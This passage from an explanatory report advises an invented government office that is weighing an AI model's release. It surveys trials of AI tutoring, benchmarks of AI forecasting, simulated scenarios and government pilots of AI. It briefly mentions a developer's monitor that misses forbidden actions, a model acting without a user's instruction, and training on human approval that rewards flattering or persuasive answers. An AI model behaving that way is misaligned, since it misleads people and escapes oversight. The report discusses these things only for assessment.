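The Maryland chatbot probably did not cause most of that drop, because few students used it. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, quotes the Maryland paper's figure that about 15 per cent of the students with access ever opened it. About 40 per cent of those used it only once. If the chatbot harmed only the students who used it, it would have had to cut their grades by 0.37 / 0.15, or about 2.5 SD, to lower the average by 0.37 SD. That would move an average student almost to the bottom of the class. The same calculation for online participation gives an implausible 6 SD.

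Something else must have differed between the two groups, and with 15 instructors on each side, it could easily be the instructors. They award the grades and decide how many quizzes to set, so a few stricter graders or lighter online courses could produce both results. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor displaced other learning activities. That may be true of the students who used it, some of whom reported asking their instructors fewer questions, but it can't explain the results of the large majority who never used it.

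Few of these students were getting tutoring, either. The chatbot gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer at the end of the term. About 74 per cent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and 11 per cent for practice or test preparation. In Sierra Leone, by contrast, pupils sought a direct answer in only 5 per cent of conversations, and three-quarters of Gemini's messages contained a guiding question.

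Pupils in Sierra Leone also used the tool far more. About 69 per cent of them reached the 12 hours Google had asked for, and classes averaged about 15 hours. Their teachers used it in compulsory lessons, and the pupils then discussed the work together. In Tennessee the sessions were also compulsory, but asking the tutor for help was optional, and most pupils usually didn't. Khan Academy has since made Khanmigo start automatically during practice.

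The comparison groups differed too. The Sierra Leone classes without Gemini had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers, while many of the Tennessee pupils without Khanmigo had other practice software. The Maryland students without the official chatbot could presumably still use ChatGPT. The same tutor can therefore appear more or less effective depending on what the comparison group has.

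A fourth trial, with university students like those at Maryland, found a gain. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors in 55 classes design their own AI tools, with technical help. They randomly assigned classes to start at once or a term later. Many instructors built coaches that questioned students, or tutors for exam practice. The researchers compared scores on exams taken without AI, usually in person and on paper, with scores from the same classes in earlier years. The AI classes gained 0.26 SD when the researchers compared classes and 0.32 SD when they compared students.

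Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' knowledge of their students. That is plausible, but they did not randomly assign any class to an off-the-shelf chatbot, so they can't tell how much the instructors' designs added. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both this study and the earlier Turkish trial, which found harm.

Limiting access to an AI tutor does not always help. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) randomly assigned 334 university students to a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor they could use only after reading on their own, or a textbook with unrestricted access to the tutor. Access to the tutor raised scores on a later test, taken without it, by 0.23 standard deviations, and the gain came mainly from unrestricted access. There may be less work for a chatbot to take over when students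 are trying to understand a text, as these were, than when they are solving problems. The office could let analysts ask anything about a paper and keep the hints-only rule for exercises.

### Software engineers learning a new library

In the trial closest to the office's situation, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 working software engineers, mostly junior, to build two features with Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as they could. They then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

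The AI users averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, and the engineers who wrote the code by hand averaged 67 per cent. The difference was 0.74 SD, so a typical AI user would have ranked at about the 23rd percentile of the hand-coding group. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which ask people to find out why code fails. That is worrying because much of the work of the office's analysts is spotting faults in AI-produced work.

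The average hides a wide spread. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the number of people in each group:

| How the engineer used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
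| Had it find and fix the errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked follow-up questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69 per cent, about the same as the engineers without AI, while the 12 in the top three rows averaged 33 per cent. The people who only asked about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed the whole task to AI, but the extra time seems worthwhile. They ran into many errors and solved them alone, and the researchers suspect that the engineers without AI learned to debug by solving errors.

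Only two engineers used the method behind the 86 per cent score, which is far too few to recommend it, although the office could reasonably try it. The engineers also chose how to work, so the keener or more able ones may have asked better questions. Shen and Tamkin do not claim that the method caused the score. The assistant was GPT-4o, which is now outdated. The engineers took the quiz straight after the task, so the trial can't show how much they knew a month later.

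Other studies support this. In trials described in the skill-formation review, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 SD. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Shen and Tamkin cite research that compared AI to an "exoskeleton". Consultants without a technical background gained data science abilities while using it, but lost them when they no longer had the tool.

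These people never acquired the skill, which is different from losing it. An experienced statistician who hands routine calculations to an AI may keep the skill for years. Anthropic suggests that AI might speed up work people already know how to do while making it harder for them to learn something new. The office should therefore let its experts delegate more freely than its beginners. A beginner who always delegates will also be easier to mislead if the tool's advice is slanted.

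A team can also lose track of its own work without noticing. *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) describes a student software team that found in its seventh week that it couldn't make simple changes without breaking something, because nobody could explain why they had designed the program that way. The office would be in a similar position if an AI wrote its assessment and the minister asked why the assessment discounted one of the tests.

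### How far this applies to officials and researchers

None of these trials enrolled civil servants, legislators, their staff or people on AI safety training programmes. Most of the learners were school pupils and university students, and most of the subjects had clear right answers. The evidence on professionals comes largely from Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 engineers and the research on consultants. In a smaller study, *Prompt Coach* (2026), 15 professional developers spent an hour learning from an AI tutor how to write better instructions for AI coding tools. The study compared their scores before and after but had no comparison group, so practice alone might explain any improvement.

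The difference between asking for an explanation and asking for a finished answer appeared among Turkish teenagers, adults and working engineers, so it probably applies to officials too. But the 0.26 SD gain in Sierra Leone is no guide to how much an official would learn about machine learning from 12 hours with a tutor, because those pupils were learning a school subject in scheduled lessons from teachers who had planned the work.

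Stronger pupils gained more in Sierra Leone, but that finding compares pupils in the same classes, so it doesn't show that well-educated officials would gain even more. Officials also have less time set aside for learning. Pupils in Tennessee had a daily session and still hardly talked to the tutor, so an optional chatbot may get even less use from an analyst with a backlog of records to read.

The tutor may be less reliable on the office's subjects. Northcutt and colleagues let students dispute the answers to the AI's practice problems, and they disputed about 11 per cent of the quantitative answers from GPT-5.4 mini, a small model. Some of those students may have been wrong, but they knew enough to object, and an analyst new to a field does not. An AI is also more likely to be wrong about a monitoring method from last month than about school algebra. For recent methods, the tutor should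 teach from papers the office has checked, and it should not run on the developer's model.

A government could find out whether training like this works for its staff by copying the delayed start that Li and colleagues used. A civil-service college could randomly assign staff to begin in January or April, then test everyone in March without AI. The test could involve finding flaws planted in a short safety case. Measuring only the time an assistant saves would not be enough, because Shen and Tamkin's trial shows that people can finish a task on time but learn much less from it.

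The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect, *d*, measured in SD. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For an effect as large as the one among the engineers (0.74 SD) that is 29 in each group, and for a gain of 0.26 SD it is 232. The office's ten analysts could not detect either. Most AI safety programmes and legislative staffs are probably too small as well, so several would have to pool their trainees and agree on one test.

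In the meantime, the office can run the five steps as a reasonable bet. Each analyst would need nine hours, with one for diagnosis, six for practice, one for a test without the tool and one for a second test a week later. That is 90 hours, or 12 working days, for all ten analysts, and less if only those who need a subject learn it. An analyst who fails the last test should not sign off on records that depend on that subject. The office can give those records to a colleague who passed, or pay an outside specialist for a day.

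## Preparing forecasts, scenarios and briefings for decisions

Once the invented office has judged the developer's evidence, the minister will also want to know what is likely to happen with or without the release. The office can only estimate that and find out later how good its estimates were.

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three AI tools to inform decisions. The first is a forecaster that people query like a search engine. The second plays out scenarios, and the third analyses public information to explain what companies and governments are doing. Forethought thinks current models could run useful basic versions.

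### Turning a vague question into ones that resolve

Suppose the minister asks, "Will this model cause trouble?" No event would settle that question. A question that someone can forecast and later score needs an event, a deadline and a source that decides the answer. In Forethought's design, the forecaster would draft several such versions of a question, pick a few, perhaps with the user's help, and explain how the answers might differ from what the user really wanted to know. The office might end up with these three:

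- Within six months of release, will the developer withdraw or restrict the model because of something it did without a user's instruction?
- By the end of June, will an outside laboratory publish a test in which the developer's monitor misses more than 10 of 100 forbidden actions?
- If the minister refuses the release, will another company release an equally capable model within three months?

If a developer hides an incident, the answer to the first question will be "no", so a low probability could mean either that the model is safe or that the developer would hide an incident. The second question helps because its answer doesn't come from the developer. The third would need a named benchmark to define "equally capable".

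The first question can resolve only if the minister accepts the release, and the third only if the minister refuses, so the office will never learn how accurate one of those two forecasts was.

### Base rates and first estimates

A *base rate* is how often something has happened in similar cases. Suppose developers withdrew or restricted 6 of 40 comparable models within six months, or 15 per cent. This developer did so with two of its five earlier models, or 40 per cent, but five is a small sample. One compromise is to add ten hypothetical releases to the developer's record and assume that 1.5 of them were withdrawn or restricted, matching the general rate. That gives 3.5 out of 15, or 23 per cent. Adding five releases instead would give about 28 per cent, and adding 40 would give about 18. The analysts should write down how many they added and why. AI can suggest comparable models, but an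 analyst should check the list, because the choice of cases can easily change the answer more than any later step.

Next, each analyst adjusts the base rate for what is special about this case. The forecasting platform Metaculus has its own AI bots write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, a scenario that leads to "no" and a scenario that leads to "yes" before they give a probability, and people can do the same. Each analyst should record a probability before seeing anyone else's or the AI's.

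The office can then run several AI forecasters and take the median. It should use a handful of systems with good records, because larger groups can do worse. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, the best single bot scored 4.51 points per question below a team of professionals. Teams of two to ten bots scored only about 2 points below the professionals, but much larger teams did clearly worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the summer, the ten best bots almost matched the professionals, while all 274 together scored 12.08 points below them.

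### The Brier score

The usual way to score forecasts is the *Brier score*, which is the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0, and lower scores are better. Suppose the office forecasts ten events and eight of them happen:

- Always saying 80 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16.
- Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.5² = 0.25.
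- Always saying 95 per cent scores 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.95² = 0.1825.

The forecaster who said 95 per cent did slightly better on the eight events that happened and much worse on the two that didn't. Always saying 65 per cent would also score 0.1825, because the score for these ten events is 0.16 plus the square of the forecast's distance from 80 per cent. Overconfidence therefore worsens the score as much as underconfidence of the same size.

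Giving all ten events an 80 per cent chance is perfectly *calibrated* if eight of them happen, because the stated probability matches how often the events happen. But it does little to help a minister who wants to know which two will not happen. A forecaster who gave 90 per cent to the eight that happened and 10 per cent to the other two would score 0.01.

The benchmark ForecastBench now reports a *Brier Index*, on which 50 is as good as a coin flip and 100 is perfect, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so in the example, always saying 80 per cent would score 60 and always saying 95 per cent would score about 57.

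### How AI forecasters compare with people

Metaculus asks AI bots and professional forecasters the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus used the remaining questions to pick the ten best bots, then scored their combined forecasts against the professionals'. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

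| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots improved suddenly, after four seasons without a clear trend. The last two gaps between bots and professionals are too small to distinguish from chance, though Metaculus warns that this is not the same as a tie. The best individual professionals are still ahead of the best individual bots. According to Wilson, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

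ForecastBench compares AI with *superforecasters*, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. Half of its questions come from data series such as economic statistics, and half from prediction platforms where people bet or vote on events. Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, published in 2026, found superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would match them in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July the institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The top system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them on the platform questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

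The human forecasts in that comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered once. The institute uses statistics to compare them with AI systems that later answered different questions. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that these superforecasters worked largely alone, although research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the point is fair. *Not So Fast* also says that Metaculus professionals lead "by a large margin", which is no longer true.

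A harder problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price for each platform question, so a system can score well by repeating it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none demonstrably did better. This comparison is a little harsh because the forecasters had seen a price ten days older. But copying that older price would have given a Brier Index of 70.9, which three-quarters of leaderboard entries did not beat. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

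Dominus also compared the institute's own basic models, which lack search tools, with and without the market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, hardly better than a coin flip. There is unlikely to be a market on whether a particular monitor will fail, so a plain chatbot's forecast on that question may be of little use to the office. The Metaculus results are better evidence for such questions because the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

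AI forecasts can be useful even where a market already exists. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that its system did worse than the market consensus on a set of heavily traded questions, but an average of the two did better than the market alone. The Financial Times found a limit to this when it tested an AI forecaster on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied on market trackers.

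Other evidence is more informal. On 20 August 2026 a bot led the Summer Metaculus Cup, an open contest, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. That helped change the mind of de Neufville (2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), who a year earlier had thought AI could not compete with the best people. De Neufville now works with an AI forecasting company. One founder told Alexander (2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*) that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, but founders whose systems lost money are less likely to have mentioned it. Some papers claim superhuman results from testing models on past events, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, argues against trusting these results because information about the outcomes can leak into the test.

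For questions that resolve within a few months, the office can reasonably treat a small team of good AI forecasters as roughly equal to a team of professionals, which it could not hire for six weeks.

### Why short-term questions say little about unprecedented ones

The minister worries most about a kind of harm that no AI model has yet caused. A record of forecasting Tesla's deliveries does not transfer easily to forecasting such a harm. Good Judgment noted in April that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions had resolved, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Forethought concedes that base rates often help least on the most important questions, and that current models often fail to recognise when a question is unlike anything they have seen.

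Some habits that help forecasters win tournaments may do harm during the transition to advanced AI. The Metaculus prompt for bots includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is good advice for most questions over three months, but it could mislead during the transition, because the pace of AI development can change quickly.

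Brier scores also barely reflect errors in forecasts of rare events. Suppose the true chance of a disaster after release is 0.1 per cent and a forecaster says 1 per cent. A minister would care a great deal about that tenfold error, but it raises the expected Brier score by only 0.009², or 0.00008, which is too little to detect in a season's results. Waiting for disasters to happen would not work either. If one release in 100 led to a disaster, regulators would need about 300 releases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, by the same arithmetic as for flawed records.

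In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, both superforecasters and specialists in particular risks, about long-term dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on these. Near-term accuracy therefore gives a minister little reason to favor either a superforecaster or a specialist when they disagree about the risk in 2100.

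To address this, the office can look for earlier events that would make the feared one more likely, as Forethought's forecaster would suggest, and forecast those. The second question on its list is about such an event. The office should also mark every probability in the briefing to show whether forecasters have a record on similar questions, so that readers can tell a figure of 23 per cent based on 45 past releases from a figure of 1 per cent based only on argument.

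### Scenarios with a "game master"

When probabilities are this weak, the analysts can still explore how events might unfold. Governments already do this with role-playing exercises, in which people play the ministers and companies and a referee decides what happens after each move. These take experts and a lot of time. Forethought proposes to automate them:

1. The user describes a situation and a possible decision, and the system asks about missing details.
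2. It identifies the main actors and forces, and researches them if necessary.
3. It moves forward in steps. AI models choose what each actor does, and another model, the "game master", judges the effects.
4. It repeats the whole exercise hundreds of times.
5. It looks for patterns across the runs and reports the common outcomes, the turning points and what changes if the user tries something else.

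The actors in the office's exercise might be the developer, two rivals, the minister and a foreign government. The analysts could run the exercise once with the release accepted and once with it refused.

Forethought's main doubt is whether the scenarios can be validated. Nobody can check scenarios about 2030 until 2030, and a coherent story may not capture what really drives events. Testing the system on past episodes, or against expert judgement, helps only partly. Any bias in the game master also affects everything that follows. Suppose a run ends well only if governments handle all ten of its crises. If the game master gives them a 90 per cent chance of handling each one, about 35 per cent of runs end well. At 95 per cent, about 60 per cent do, so a game master that is five points too optimistic would make the release look much safer.

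The office therefore should not present "the model was withdrawn in 12 per cent of simulations" to the minister as a forecast. It can rerun the scenarios with a different model as game master. If the share jumps from 12 to 45 per cent, the number mostly reflects the choice of game master. The runs can still be useful if they raise a possibility the analysts had not considered, such as a rival buying the developer's unreleased model, because the analysts can then write a proper forecasting question about it and forecast that. Forethought similarly argues that even a basic version would be useful, since scenario planning has always been more about stretching people's thinking than about prediction.

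### Reading the public record

The third design would help people interpret current events through *open-source intelligence* (OSINT), the analysis of publicly available information such as financial filings, job advertisements and past statements. In Forethought's sketch, a user could click on a news story and get a page on who gains from the event and what it suggests about matters nobody has announced. The system would compare each story with its database of facts and earlier inferences about organisations and people, then summarise the result.

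Suppose the developer suddenly moves its release date up by a month. The system might offer three explanations, with evidence for each: a rival's launch, a deadline in a large contract, or a wish to release before a new law takes effect. An analyst could then ask the developer about the contract.

Forethought gives two main weaknesses. The first is that much of the relevant information is private, especially where analysis would be most valuable, and companies that know about such tools will have more reason to choose carefully what they reveal. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment show how much can stay private. The second is false confidence. It is easy to generate plausible theories about motives but hard, sometimes impossible, to tell from public information which is right. One of Forethought's suggested projects would put odds on rival accounts of an event, for example a 23 per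 cent chance that a foreign state was behind a hack and a 77 per cent chance that an insider was. Those odds look precise, but nobody can score them unless the culprit is eventually identified. Forethought suggests building a record in areas where motives eventually become clear, such as company earnings, and having the system turn its theories into checkable predictions.

### Briefings, and what governments have found

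The analysts now have to fit all this onto a page or two. The same series by Forethought includes "automated deep briefings", in which an AI assistant prepares the relevant facts for a person's decisions. Forethought calls the series early sketches and expects some of the real tools to look quite different. A briefing tool selects which facts to include, and a reader who sees only the briefing cannot tell what was left out. (A later section covers slanted advice.) The office could let AI draft the text, but the analysts should first settle what it must include: the forecasts for both options, two or three turning points from the scenarios, the strongest disagreement among the analysts, and any result that nobody in the office understands.

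Governments have begun to use AI for parts of this work, with the best results in sorting large amounts of text. The UK government's tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results (UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*). According to the announcement, Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. That comparison favours the tool, since it is easier to match either of two groups than one in particular. Consult still did well on a fairer comparison, using a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. The team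 also read the responses of important organisations in full. By July 2026 there was a waiting list, and the government planned a full rollout for 2027 (UK government's *Consult*, 2026). MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that English planning authorities that tried a similar tool also found it useful for large volumes of comments, but not a replacement for their officers' expertise.

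Writing and analysis have gone less well, although most of the evaluations tested models that are now old. In the Behavioural Insights Team's *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (2024), one researcher reviewed the evidence on technology and economic growth with AI tools, and another did so without them. The AI-assisted review took 23 per cent less time overall. But the officials who commissioned the work judged the human-only first draft stronger, and the AI-assisted draft needed 27.5 hours of revision, compared with 18.25 for the other, according to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025). The two reviews reached broadly similar conclusions on two points out of three but shared only 4 of their 38 references. Because only one researcher worked on each review, the differences may be due as much to the researchers as to the tools.

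A larger trial gave 1,000 UK trade officials Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024. About a third of them kept diaries of their use, which included 114 cases of drafting a report or briefing. The evaluators counted time spent on unused output as a loss, which many such studies neglect. They found small time savings on most tasks, with the largest on writing, and 72 per cent of those who answered were satisfied. They found no evidence that the savings had made the department more productive, and colleagues without the tool hadn't noticed any improvement. Users reported invented facts and were inconsistent about checking the output (Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025)). The government's announcement about Consult cites another Copilot trial that found possible savings of two weeks per official per year. Both findings can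 be right if officials use the time they save on something that doesn't show up in the department's work.

*AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot for the UK Foreign Office, which involved 20 days of research between October 2024 and March 2025. The AI tools were useful for getting to know a subject but less effective at producing valid, verifiable information quickly, and they were especially limited on complex questions. The forecasting results suggest that newer tools are better. Nesta, a British innovation charity, has since tested one called Policy Atlas on live policy questions with 40 users at the health department (Kanders, 2026, *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?*).

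The method of analysis also affects what a minister hears. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations documents using four AI methods and found no technical rule for choosing between them. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) concludes that officials have to make the choice themselves, weighing speed, cost, depth and oversight. The office should name its method in the briefing.

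In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The agency also plans AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgements and check drafts against its standards (Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026)). According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), nobody at the agency helped write the report. Neither article includes any measure of the report's quality.

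Two months later, the CIA's own journal published *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, in which Pfaff (2026) warns that AI shapes an analyst's thinking before there is a draft to review, because it influences how the analyst frames the problem and which options come up. AI-written assessments also sound authoritative, and an analyst under time pressure may accept them uncritically. Pfaff recommends that agencies mark what AI contributed and with which prompts, require dissent and alternative analyses, use several models, train analysts to question the output, and keep logs so that reviewers can trace mistakes. These recommendations are sensible, and using several models should take little extra effort for an office that already runs several forecasters. Pfaff also holds that AI cannot think, which is hard to reconcile with AI's mathematical work in 2026, but the advice does not depend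 on that claim.

### Who gains most from better foresight

A company could use the same tools to mislead the minister, rehearsing announcements in simulated scenarios until it found one that no regulator saw through. Forethought raises this objection to its own designs. It also warns that if forecasts keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest actors will have the best forecasts and could use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

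Forethought replies that the tools are most likely to do good if many people have them. When journalists, opposition parties and small governments can all get a similar analysis, it is harder for anyone to manipulate the story or take advantage of what others don't know. Its best guess is that the tools would help on balance, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting.

The reply works well against schemes that depend on other people's ignorance. It is weaker on differences in money, because people with the same tool can still have different budgets to run it. Forethought also expects the first users to be governments, companies and other organisations, so the wide distribution its argument needs will not happen by itself. Evidence from the Metaculus tournaments is mixed. In spring 2026 a bot whose code anyone can copy for free came 11th out of 173. But for the first time none of Metaculus's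 own simple bots reached the top ten, so elaborate systems may be pulling ahead.

A government could narrow the gap by paying for the legislature's research staff and smaller public bodies to use the same forecasting systems as its ministries. The office can help by publishing its questions and probabilities once the minister has decided, leaving out anything confidential.

### Scoring what happened

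Six months later, an analyst looks up the answers and scores the analysts, each AI forecaster and the combined forecast separately. With only a few questions, the scores are poor evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 80 per cent of the time, and that one forecaster always says 80 per cent and another always says 95. Over ten questions, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score about 38 per cent of the time, by luck. The office would need about 220 resolved questions for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the accurate forecaster was better. Several offices could reach that number by pooling their questions. A handful of questions is enough to catch only gross errors, such as giving a 2 per cent chance to an event that then happens, which adds a penalty of 0.96 points on its own.

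The analysts should also reread the minister's original question. If the model caused trouble in a way that none of their forecasting questions covered, the office could have an excellent Brier score and still have given the minister a bad briefing.

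## Using AI on philosophical questions that have no answer key

Even perfect forecasts would not settle the minister's decision. If the invented office knew that releasing the model would save thousands of patients and carry a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster, the minister would still have to judge whether the benefit justifies the risk. Other questions are just as hard to settle with evidence, such as whether the model has interests of its own, so that deleting it could wrong it, and which choices the minister should keep reversible. A government can tighten a licence next year, but it cannot recall a model once the public has been able to download it.

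Analysts who agree on every fact may still give different advice. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes the same thing among judges, who can reach different judgments from the same statutes and precedents because they hold different views of what law is.

People often get philosophical questions wrong, but most of these mistakes do limited damage, as Carlsmith (2026) notes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) A mistake becomes existential only if it sends people permanently down the wrong path, as early decisions about settling space might. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill similarly warns that locking in today's best guesses about a good future could make errors permanent before anyone notices them. An office that is unsure of its philosophy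 therefore has some reason to prefer the option that the minister can undo. But refusing a release can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die while they wait.

### Why feedback is missing

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls such questions *conceptual*, meaning that people have no realistic way to look up the answer and no accepted method for finding it, but can make progress by weighing arguments. Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right. Carlsmith points out that even people who judge the safety of a new technology can practise on lower-stakes cases, whereas people working on ethics never get this kind of feedback. Opinions can converge over the centuries, but the consensus may be wrong.

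Training on human approval makes this worse. Raters compare two answers and pick the one they think is better, and training makes similar answers more likely. Raters can check the sums in an arithmetic answer, but when the question is whether deleting an AI system is wrong, they can only pick the answer they find more convincing. The model therefore learns whatever convinces them, which may include a confident tone or agreement with their own views.

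Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compares AI's attempts at philosophy with the hands that image generators used to draw, often with four or six fingers. Anyone can spot a sixth finger, and developers can take more photographs of hands, but good philosophy is scarce, hard to produce and hard to recognise. Dai later noted that image generators had become much better at hands, as the comparison would predict.

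Dai's larger worry is that AI will advance technology faster than philosophy, leaving people without the wisdom to handle what they invent. If people could permanently fix a society's values, for example, many might do so to show loyalty to a religion or ideology. AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 fits this worry, because proof checkers provide the feedback that philosophy lacks.

A commenter replied that answers that look good but are bad are a problem in many subjects, including economic policy, and that researchers should work on the general problem. Dai answered that countries can probably recover from bad economic policies. The commenter may be right that one training method could fix the problem in both economic policy and philosophy, but nobody could confirm that it had worked in philosophy.

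### Proposals for AI-assisted philosophy

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry about moral errors and propose using AI to prevent them, either by helping people reflect or by tackling hard philosophical questions directly. They also fear that superintelligent systems with poor philosophical grounding could go badly wrong. Clay and Ontiveros, writing for other philosophers, argue that AI tools could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did.

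Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, thinks there is about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. In one of the essay's two main plans, philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, the improved systems grade the next generation, and so on. This works only if each grader can recognise better philosophy than it can produce, and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubts that the plan would work well enough.

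The second plan comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason by different rules, for instance about how far to trust intuitions. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, then ask the best performer the questions whose answers can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that getting ethics right may depend on starting with the right intuitions, and success at forecasting would not test those.

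Carlsmith doubts that these questions always have one correct answer. For example, people could extend their existing moral ideas to medical experiments on pigs in several ways. Digital minds are even further from the cases people developed those ideas for. If there is no single answer, an AI system has to reason in ways that people would endorse on reflection, so people cannot simply hand the question over.

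In the Forethought essay described earlier, Finnveden proposes experiments to find out which arguments and which *decompositions* (ways of splitting a question into smaller ones) lead people to the truth. Researchers could run them on forecasting questions that resolve within a year, and look for lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to mislead. Finnveden suspects that the lessons may differ between technical and politically charged subjects. Applying them to ethics would therefore be a guess, though a better one than assuming that persuasive arguments are sound.

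Other ideas would give people more time to work on philosophy. Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* describes two slightly more hopeful scenarios. In one, humanity stops technological progress before it settles space and spends thousands or millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with AI help. In the other, AI systems that accept correction protect users who care about philosophy until those users have worked it out. A minister with six weeks can do neither, but the same reasoning supports keeping options open.

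### Wisdom as a design target

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts ran an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. Cotton-Barratt argued in the announcement, *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, that people make wiser choices when they understand more and have wise advice. AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports 90 entries, and the winners disagreed about whether AI should be "wise" at all.

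Rudolf Laine, who won the top prize, argued that much wisdom consists of applying the results of past thinking, stored as habits and culture, instead of solving each problem afresh. Laine expects such stored wisdom to matter less when the world changes quickly. One of the judges, the philosopher David Manley, objected that wise people can say why following an inherited practice makes sense, rather than copying it blindly. Another entrant, Oscar Delaney, argued tentatively against making AI wise, because wise intuitions are easy to state but hard to justify, and people need to be able to check the reasons behind what early powerful systems propose.

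Samuel Johnson and colleagues' *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024) treats wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis alone cannot solve. The strategies include knowing the limits of one's knowledge, taking other people's perspectives and adapting to the context. Delaney's objection has less force against this account of wisdom, because people can test whether a tool uses these strategies. For example, the office can ask a tool to state the developer's position and then ask the developer whether the statement is fair.

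Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley proposed that government advisers build systems that answer the questions people should have asked. If a minister asks only how risky releasing a model is, such a system might also address who could stop the model if something went wrong afterwards.

### How well models judge arguments

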